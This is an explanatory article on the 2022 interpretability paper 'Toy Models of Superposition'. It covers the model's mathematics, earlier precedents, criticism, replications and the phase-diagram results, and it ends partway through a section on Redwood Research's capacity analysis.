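# How "Toy Models of Superposition" was received, and how superposition came to be seen as interpretability's central problem

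## What did the 2022 paper show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained neural network by working out from the numbers inside it what it computes. Training sets these numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. In September 2022, sixteen researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard published *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a long article on one obstacle to reading those numbers. They trained networks small enough to understand in detail and showed that such networks can store more properties of their input than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it offered an explanation for something that had frustrated interpretability researchers for years.

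### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies an activation function to each sum. One of the simplest activation functions, the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list, and its value on a particular input is its activation. If a layer has 512 neurons, each input produces 512 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. This space is called the layer's activation space, and each neuron is one of its axes.

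A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Researchers dispute the exact definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three, and worked with the idea that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. In the simplest case, a feature has its own neuron. More generally, it has a direction in activation space, which can be at any angle to the axes. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations extend along that direction. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, gave an early example. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". This suggests that gender has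 a direction, which need not line up with any single coordinate. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in general, and Elhage and colleagues took it as their starting point.

Researchers had a practical reason to hope that features would line up with individual neurons. In an informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared a network to a compiled computer program, with weights as the instructions and activations as the variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for, and a weight likewise makes sense only once one knows what the activations it connects represent. Researchers can't study the activations as a whole, because the volume of a space grows exponentially with the number of its dimensions, so they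 have to break them into parts that make sense separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions, and Olah argued that this often encourages features to line up with those axes. Where they do, a researcher can study a layer one neuron at a time.

In image classifiers this worked fairly well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the network InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. They gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors detect curves. For one of these, they set a curve detector's weights by hand and checked that it behaved like the original. They also found neurons that respond to more than one feature, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts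 of cars and cat legs. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one feature monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Neurons in language models turned out to be much harder to interpret. These neurons are in the MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the MLP neurons in standard models, and that despite significant effort they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model. A blog post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which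 the neurons of a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) later described in *Towards Monosemanticity* a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Later results for neurons have been somewhat better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit (the group of connected units that together carry out a computation) behind subject–verb agreement in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. That is about as compact as circuits found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large learned set of directions. Many researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons hopeless. Neurons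 had looked worse partly because previous comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, after a further round of mixing, where circuits come out about a hundred times larger. The result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, since each of the 200 may respond to quite different things in other texts.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neuron responds to unrelated things because the network has more useful features than neurons and so cannot give every feature its own axis. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with m. A layer that uses those directions can hold many more features, but the features interfere with each other. When one is active, features with nearby directions look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if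 features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Two sparse features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network noisily simulating a much larger one.

The explanatory post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that polysemantic neurons are consistent with this hypothesis but do not prove it. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons could have feature directions that do not line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features without any superposition. To settle whether superposition happens, someone had to find it in a network whose features were known in advance.

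### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the features. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S, the sparsity, and present with probability p = 1 − S, the density. When it is present, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, every feature has the same S and appears independently of the rest. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which represents how much a real task would depend on it. For example, an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart benefits a lot from detecting floppy ears and very little from detecting many other features.

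The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a layer of m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then get them back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the small layer, so h is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its value. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and multiplying h by it measures how far h extends along each feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

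L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by the feature's importance and added up over all the inputs.

The model uses W twice, whereas most networks would learn a second table for the second step. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that if the feature directions were at right angles and of length one, Wᵀ would undo W exactly, and it would nearly do so if they were nearly at right angles. Reusing W also makes the trained network easy to inspect. The two steps combine into WᵀWx + b, and the table WᵀW shows how strongly the network stores each feature (on the diagonal) and how much each pair of features overlaps (everywhere else). Researchers still use the same equations. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adopts them with one change, making all the features equally important.

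In the paper's opening demonstration, a network is trained to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features are always present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores the four most important as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

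In a somewhat larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, identical except that it had no ReLU at the end. The linear model always stored only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when features were always present, but it stored more as they became rarer. At first only the less important features shared dimensions, but at high sparsity every feature did. The results were essentially the same, at a larger scale, with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

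### Why one ReLU makes the difference

The linear model is the easier one to understand. Adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, Elhage and colleagues wrote its loss, roughly, as a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction, which is 0 for a feature the network leaves out and about 1 for one it stores fully. The first part therefore falls as the network stores more features. The paper calls this feature benefit. The second part is interference. Wⱼ · Wᵢ measures the overlap between two directions. It is zero if they are at right angles, positive if they point partly the same way, and negative if they point partly in opposite ways. The formula squares the overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size.

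Suppose two features, each of importance 1, compete for a single dimension. Storing one and leaving out the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both at full length, in opposite directions, gives an overlap of −1, which adds a loss of 1 for each feature, or 2 in total. Shortening the two directions reduces the loss to 1 at best, so sharing the dimension is no better than storing one feature. If one feature is more important, sharing is strictly worse than storing only that feature. This is why the linear model keeps only the top features, even when the features are made sparser.

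For the ReLU model the authors sorted the inputs by how many features are active. Writing Lₖ for the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, they split the total like this:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

As S gets close to 1, the first two terms dominate. L₀ is the loss on an empty input and does no more than penalise positive biases, so the interesting term is L₁, where a single feature is active. When that feature has its full value of 1, L₁ comes to:

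Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The two forces are the same as before, but the interference part now contains a ReLU. If the overlap is negative and the bias is zero or below, the ReLU outputs zero, so the interference adds nothing to the loss.

In the earlier example, two features point in opposite directions and the bias is zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the first output is correctly 0.8. The second output would be −0.8 without the ReLU, but the ReLU changes it to 0, which is correct because the second feature is absent.

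The antipodal arrangement makes errors only when both features are present. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Both features are present with probability p², whereas leaving a feature out causes an error whenever it appears, with probability p. For two equally important features with values distributed as in the paper, the antipodal arrangement has an average squared error of p²/3. Storing one feature and always guessing the average for the other has an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. At 90% sparsity (p = 0.1), the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing is better by a factor of nine. When both features are always present, the errors are 0.33 and 0.08, so sharing is worse.

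In a pentagon, some interference gets past the ReLU, because five directions in a plane cannot all be at least 90 degrees apart. Each direction in a regular pentagon has two others at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.81, which the ReLU removes. It also has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of +0.31, which the ReLU lets through. Training settles on a slightly negative bias for these features, which removes some of the interference, and lengthens the directions to compensate. For a feature that the network leaves out, the bias instead supplies the average value as a guess. Some error remains in the pentagon even when only one feature is active, which helps explain why it appears only at a higher sparsity than the antipodal pairs. When several features are active at once, their interference adds up, but "Toy Models of Superposition" does not write out those terms.

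### What the authors claimed for it

The small layer described so far has no neurons in the strict sense, because it has no activation function and its axes are no more special than any other directions. To connect superposition with polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the small layer and trained networks with 10 features and 5 neurons. At densities above about 0.5, every neuron was monosemantic. Between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 0.08, every neuron was polysemantic. Making features rarer can therefore be enough to turn monosemantic neurons polysemantic, and both kinds can exist in the same layer.

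This experiment calls for some caution. For each network they displayed, the authors trained 1,000 and picked the one with the lowest loss. The extra ReLU also doesn't help with the task, and if its layer has a bias, training shifts the neurons' inputs to positive values, where the ReLU has no effect. The authors considered this a significant weakness of the set-up and moved on to computing absolute values, a task that needs the activation function.

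The paper lists five key results about its toy models. Superposition occurs in them. Both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form. The networks can perform at least some kinds of computation on features in superposition. Whether a feature is stored in superposition depends on a phase change, an abrupt switch from one way of storing it to another. Features in superposition arrange themselves into geometric structures such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

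"Toy Models of Superposition" gives strong evidence that superposition occurs in its toy models, because the features were there by construction. Elhage and colleagues therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of the model. With a real network, a researcher who describes the activations as many overlapping features may only have found a convenient description. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results before publication, writing their own code from an early draft.

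The authors wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" from the toy models to real networks. Their intuition was that superposition itself, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, would likely carry over. Perhaps the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, would too. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can disturb an important feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones, and the toy models' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The authors were much less certain that the geometry would carry over, or the results on learning dynamics, where features jumped suddenly between different fractions of a dimension during training. They wrote that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true", and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to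 the toy model.

The optimistic half of the assessment rested on a match between the toy models and four observations about real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist, and they often share a layer with clean ones. In InceptionV1 they become more common in later layers, where features are more abstract and so presumably rarer. They are also extremely common in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to distinguish very rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The toy models account for all four observations. But these are qualitative patterns that the authors already knew about, and they had taken up the subject partly to explain clean and messy neurons, so the match is a weaker test than a new prediction would have been. It also concerns polysemantic neurons, which can arise without superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an Anthropic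 paper on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, describes the toy models' achievement modestly, as showing that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations".

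## How new was the idea of superposition?

Elhage and colleagues wrote in their introduction that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". They pointed to earlier interpretability papers, to a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing, and to work on distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. But they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown it in a neural network. They said they had now done so, in networks whose true features they knew, and they offered a theory of when and why it happens.

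Elhage and colleagues gave more credit to others after publication. In September 2022 they traced the idea only to attempts to explain polysemantic neurons. The current web version goes further back, to work on word embeddings, and adds a section on sparse coding and a list of connections that readers sent in.

### Earlier statements of the idea

The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but a standard word embedding gives it a single list of numbers. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues at Princeton argued that this list is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings that the separate meanings would have had, which they called "linear superposition". Under a simplified model of how text is generated, they proved that the weights match how often each meaning occurs, so a word with one meaning in three-quarters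 of its uses and another in the rest would have weights of about 0.75 and 0.25.

To test this, they took random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained new embeddings. They already had embeddings for the original words, so they could calculate the predicted sum. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still at least 0.75.

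For real words, Arora and colleagues looked for a set of directions that they could combine, at most five at a time, to build every word's embedding. About 2,000 directions worked best in a 300-dimensional space. Of the five directions for "tie", one lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another lay near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "operatic" and "soprano" was a mistake. Around 100 of the 2,000 directions seemed meaningless, but the rest still far outnumbered the dimensions, which is superposition in the sense of the 2022 paper.

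The made-up words are also a partial precedent for the toy models, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. However, they had forced two meanings onto one word, so the embedding had to combine them. A toy model can leave a feature out, so it is interesting that training often leads it to represent the feature in superposition instead.

Gabriel Goh applied the idea to deeper networks in a blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), which gave the argument from sparsity that Elhage and colleagues later used. Goh used k-SVD, the same algorithm as the Princeton group, to look for feature directions in a network that compresses pictures of faces and in one that writes captions for photographs. In the face network, the directions corresponded to things like lighting, facial hair and the angle of the head. The captioning network described a photograph of a keyboard and some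 Lego figures as computer equipment. Its internal vector contained a direction for keyboards and another for skateboarders, so the network had represented the figures, though incorrectly, but left them out of the caption. Goh ended by asking why training should produce this structure, and whether sparse sums were the true form of the data or just an approximation.

Goh also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which arrived at superposition by studying neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them. The paper also gave the geometric argument about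 almost perpendicular directions. By 2020 the idea had its name and most of its reasoning, but the evidence from neurons was a suggestive circuit in a network whose true features nobody knew.

### Compressed sensing and sparse coding

Much of the mathematics was older still. Compressed sensing is the study of when one can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter list of weighted sums. This is impossible in general, but it often becomes possible if most of the original numbers are zero. Suppose that the original list has n entries, of which at most k are not zero, and that there are m sums. In various settings, recovery is possible if and only if

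m = Ω(k log(n/k))

The symbol Ω means that m must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets. That expression is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k of the n entries are nonzero.

If k stays fixed, n can grow exponentially with m. For example, if no more than five features are ever active together, adding a certain number of dimensions doubles the number of features that fit, and adding the same number again doubles it again. But k is not fixed in the toy model. Each feature is present with probability p, so about pn features are active on a typical input. Putting pn in place of k gives

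m = Ω(n p log(1/p))

At a fixed density, p log(1/p) is constant, so the maximum number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. Lowering the density allows more features per dimension. Compared with a density of 10%, the limit is about five times as high at 1% and about 33 times as high at 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues considered the linear limit good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but noted that it still allows superposition to increase dramatically as features become sparser.

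Both kinds of growth appear in later work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, at reasonable levels of sparsity (the number of features active on an input), one layer can store exponentially many features in a form that the next layer can easily use. The linear limit assumes that more features are active at once as the total grows, so the two results do not contradict each other. Which case is closer to a real language model depends on how the number of active features grows with the total.

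The toy model also differs from compressed sensing in how it recovers the original list, which matters for judging how new it was. A compressed sensing algorithm can use any amount of computation, whereas the toy model has one linear step and a ReLU. The limits of compressed sensing therefore apply to the toy model too, but the toy model may fall well short of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves such a gap for purely linear recovery. A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, includes the type of decoder in its definition of superposition.

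Compressed sensing aims to recover a whole list of numbers from weighted sums, which must keep the entries distinguishable. The toy model learns its own sums, and its features differ in importance, so it can ignore some to store others more accurately. Compressed sensing gives a limit on how many features could fit, but it doesn't explain which ones a trained network will keep.

Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the weights are also unknown. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in the 1990s to explain how the brain's primary visual cortex encodes natural images efficiently. Neuroscientists usually treat the neurons themselves as the sparse code, whereas interpretability researchers look for sparse features behind neurons that are active much of the time. Elhage and colleagues called sparse coding probably the most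 natural mathematical way to formulate the search for feature directions, and researchers later applied it to language models using sparse autoencoders.

A sparse coding algorithm will produce a set of directions for almost any data, whether or not the network uses them. Arora and colleagues ran theirs several times from different random starting points, to estimate how many directions to use, and a large fraction of the directions recurred. This shows that the result is fairly stable, but not that the embeddings are really built this way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for some confidence. If a network's activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, and the features occur in enough different combinations, then any other set of directions must either do worse than some alternative on size and brevity of description, or use at least twice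 as many features to describe some inputs. But the result assumes that the activations have this form, which the toy models could establish directly.

### Distributed codes

Neuroscientists have long discussed how a group of neurons can jointly represent something, and both they and AI researchers use the term "distributed representations". Olah (2023) argued in an informal May note, *Distributed Representations*, that the term covers two different strategies, which he called composition and superposition.

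The examples come from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. They use four shapes in four colours, making sixteen possible objects, and each neuron is either on or off. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so a red triangle turns on two of them. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four neurons have sixteen on/off patterns and each object can have its own. Olah called this maximal superposition.

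Olah argued that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns, so these codes are not just increasingly distributed versions of the same thing. Four neurons have sixteen on-off patterns. Representing four features that can occur in any combination uses all sixteen, and so does representing sixteen separate objects, which leaves no pattern for showing two objects at once. More generally, m neurons can represent either m features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never occur together.

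A compositional code lets a network apply what it has learned about red things to a red shape it has never seen, and lets a researcher study colours and shapes separately. In the dense code, a later neuron generally can't pick out a colour or shape with a weighted sum. A network can mix the two strategies when features can combine but only a few do so at a time, because this leaves unused patterns that can store more features. Olah described this as an informal version of a key result in compressed sensing. He did not claim that the distinction was new, and he asked readers for earlier references.

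A code can be fully distributed, with every neuron helping to represent every input, and still have no more features than dimensions. This distinction helps separate the 2022 paper from the neuroscience. Elhage and colleagues also emphasized how often features occur together, an emphasis they had not seen in the neuroscience they knew. Their examples were an arm that can reach for only one of several targets at a time, which would allow extreme superposition, and visual neurons that have to represent white noise, where every spatial frequency is present at once.

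The older work also addressed what neuroscientists call the binding problem, which the toy models leave out. If a scene contains a red triangle and a blue square, a list of active features includes "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" but doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that existing ideas about representing such relationships with vectors could help interpretability researchers.

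### Disentanglement and Casper's complaint

The sharpest criticism came from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. In a 2023 series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, he argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers had renamed a problem that other machine learning researchers already studied as "entanglement". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described it in 2012. Researchers who study entanglement try to learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor of the data, such as the lighting in a photograph or the rotation of an object.

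Casper complained that the early articles on polysemantic neurons had hardly engaged with this work. *Zoom In* has one sentence on it, without a citation, which describes disentanglement as essentially the same problem but adds that its researchers tend to study known features in generative models. Casper saw no reason for this to matter, since a classifier can also use features from such a model's encoder. Casper thought the new vocabulary had helped to isolate the two groups from each other, so safety researchers were missing useful methods. Casper acknowledged, however, that Elhage and colleagues had discussed related work much more thoroughly in 2022.

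In the revised version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues explained why they considered superposition and disentanglement different problems. Disentanglement researchers typically start with a representation whose axes have no special meaning and try to give them one. With neurons, the axes are already special and many of them match features, so the puzzle is why the others don't. Disentanglement research also often assumes that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition would suit a huge number of rare features that matter little individually. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be a major reason disentanglement is difficult.

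Another difference is that rotating a representation can remove some entanglement, but not superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but halfway between the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but rotating it gives each feature its own axis. If five features share the two dimensions, no rotation can do this. Casper's post equates both polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement, which is reasonable for polysemanticity but misses what is distinctive about superposition. When a commenter asked whether an older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments, Casper did not name one, and replied that disentanglement research had at least produced valuable methods.

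Casper's criticism that earlier work had been neglected was better justified. The first version of the 2022 paper did not credit Arora and colleagues or Goh with the idea of superposition, even though Arora's group had used the same word for it. Readers also pointed out connections to frames, a generalisation of the axes of a space. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that mathematicians already knew the triangle that the toy models sometimes form as the "Mercedes-Benz frame".

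Anthropic's later paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* discussed compressed sensing and frames, and said that superposition is "arguably just taking these ideas seriously" in the context of neural representations. This is fair to the older fields but slightly understates what the toy models added. They gave a first answer to Goh's question about why training would produce such a structure. When features are rare, the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues could use this account to predict when a network would ignore a feature, give it its own dimension or make it share one. Those predictions were the most original part of the paper, and other researchers could test them.

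## Did the phase diagrams hold up when others tested them?

In physics, a phase diagram maps the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Elhage and colleagues drew similar maps for features. One axis is the density of the features, and the other is one feature's importance relative to the rest. The colours show whether a trained network ignores that feature, gives it its own dimension, or stores it in superposition. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments, solved simple versions exactly, and changed the parts of the model one at a time. The general layout of the map has held up well, but the sharp borders have held up less well, and their position depends on details such as the activation function.

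### Two features in one dimension

In the simplest case, the model has one dimension for two features, so each feature's "direction" is a single number. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and both have density p. The calculation is shortest without the bias b. There are three natural ways to set the weights.

With W = [1, 0], the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, so it makes an error whenever the second feature is present. The square of a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the average loss is Ip/3.

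W = [0, 1] stores only the second feature. By the same reasoning, the loss is p/3.

W = [1, −1] stores the two features as opposites, which causes errors only when both are present. The larger feature then comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as 0, so both errors equal the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has an average square of 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

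Storing both features beats dropping the second when (1 + I)p²/6 is less than Ip/3, which simplifies to

p < 2I/(1 + I)

It beats dropping the first when

p < 2/(1 + I)

Superposition wins when both conditions hold.

| Importance of second feature (I) | 2I/(1 + I) | 2/(1 + I) | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.82 | Opposites below 18% density; above that, drop the second feature |
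| 1 | 1 | 1 | Opposites at any density below 100% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | Opposites below 18% density; above that, drop the first feature |

On the phase diagram, superposition therefore fills a wedge that is widest where the features are equally important. If one feature matters ten times as much as the other, errors on it add more to the loss, so sharing a dimension helps only if the two rarely appear together.

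Elhage and colleagues produced the same phase diagram by experiment, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The trained networks largely matched the calculation. They called the borders phase changes only in the loose sense of a "discontinuous change". A phase change in the technical sense is discontinuous only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and this network has two weights.

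In the calculated map, the change is what physicists call first-order. Two loss curves cross, so the best weights jump from one setting to another. The lowest achievable loss is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly. At I = 0.1, for example, the slope halves as the density rises past 18%.

This calculation would have produced sharp borders in any case, because it compares three fixed settings with nothing in between. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the calculated maps compare selected candidates, while the experimental maps show where training ended up, which need not be the best solution.

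"Toy Models of Superposition" also mapped three features in two dimensions. It considered four strategies: dropping the extra feature, dropping one of the others, pairing the extra feature with one of the others as opposites, or pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension. Both the calculation and the experiment again suggested abrupt changes between strategies. The paper left out a fifth strategy, in which the three features form a triangle in the plane. With equal importance and directions of length one, the triangle has a loss of about 3p²/8 when features are rare. The best of the four has a slightly lower loss, p²/3, so the omission did little harm in that case.

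### Who repeated the experiments

The web version of the paper includes comments from outside researchers, several of whom reported replications. Elhage and colleagues had invited these comments from people they had already discussed early results with.

Kshitij Sachan, a research intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced every plot in the sections on basic results and phase changes, and one of the plots on geometry. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiments in the same two sections. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the measurements of how much of a dimension each feature gets, and the sudden jumps during training. They found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, reproduced some of the basic graphs and made plots of very small models,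 which agreed with the paper's account of geometry and learning. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, reproduced the basic results and all the experiments on networks with true neurons, and got identical findings. Hobbhahn's comment also covers a follow-up paper, so it must have been added later.

Only Sachan and McGrath reported reproducing the phase diagrams. Because they wrote their own code, a programming error in the original is unlikely. Some of the findings had surprised Elhage and colleagues, so they valued this check. But everyone used the same small model and the same kind of synthetic data. The replications confirm that the model behaves as the paper describes but leave open how much the result depends on the model's design, which Sachan and McGrath each went on to investigate.

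### McGrath's extra arrangement

McGrath found a way to calculate the exact expected loss for any weights in the case of two features, one dimension and no bias. This made it possible to plot the whole loss surface and find its lowest points without choosing candidate weights in advance.

Many of the lowest points resembled the arrangements in the paper, but one was new. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so both features point the same way. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the network can no longer distinguish the two features.

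The arrangement works because the product of any two of these weights is 1/2, so the network outputs the average of the two values for both features. Suppose that the features are equally important. If only one is present, with value x, both outputs are x/2. Each is wrong by x/2, and the total squared error is x²/2, which averages 1/6. Exactly one feature is present with probability 2p(1 − p). If both are present, each output is wrong by half the difference between the values, and the total squared error averages 1/12. This happens with probability p². The loss is therefore

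2p(1 − p)/6 + p²/12 = p/3 − p²/4

At equal importance, the opposite arrangement has a loss of p²/3, so the confused one is better when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Letting the opposite weights grow longer than 1 lowers their loss slightly, but raises this threshold only to about 58%. When both features are always present, the confused arrangement has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for each of the three candidates in the original calculation.

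This result corrects the table above, in which opposites appear to win at every density below 100% when I = 1. The correction matters less for networks with a bias. At equal importance, a network that stores one feature and uses its bias to guess the average of the other has the same loss as the confused arrangement, while keeping one feature perfectly readable.

McGrath also examined the borders between phases. In one pair of examples, the best weights moved smoothly from one arrangement to another as the density changed, which explained a blurry region in the original diagram around the point where the three phases meet. But the change between the opposite and confused arrangements appeared to be a sudden jump. Some of the loss surfaces had two low points, and near a transition the lower one could be much harder for training to reach. A trained network may then settle in the wrong phase,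 which is one reason to train several networks for each point on the diagram. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised uncorrelated features could share a direction in this way.

### Capacity as a limited budget

Redwood's own analysis appeared in October 2022. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the dimensions of a layer as a budget and asked how training divides it among features. They defined the capacity of feature i as

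Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, only its own term remains in the sum and its capacity is 1. If two features have equal length and point in opposite directions, each has a capacity of 1/2. A feature that the network leaves out has a capacity of 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than D, the number of dimensions. Capacity is the same quantity as Elhage and colleagues' "feature dimensionality". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows this by multiplying the top and bottom of their formula by ‖Wᵢ‖², which gives the formula for capacity.

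If extra capacity always lowers the loss, training should use all the available capacity and divide it so that a little more would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first sliver would lower the loss by less than that amount, and a full dimension if even the last sliver lowers it by more.

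Whether features share dimensions depends on how the value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second, so it is better to spread capacity across features. With increasing returns, it is better to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to another, and superposition does not occur. This argument doesn't depend on the activation function, but it assumes that any division of the total capacity can be produced by some set of weights.

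To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model. Its task is to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results. Elhage and colleagues' main model compresses a list of features and recovers it, whereas this one has to do a computation with too few neurons. Its features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so they can be negative. With the best bias, the expected loss is

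(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first part penalises errors in a feature's weight, and the second penalises interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which here is the average of x⁴. It equals 3 for the normal distribution and is high for variables that are usually close to zero and occasionally far from it, such as sparse features. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are then spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so a kurtosis of 3 corresponds to a density of 60%, and a kurtosis of 10 to a density of 18%.

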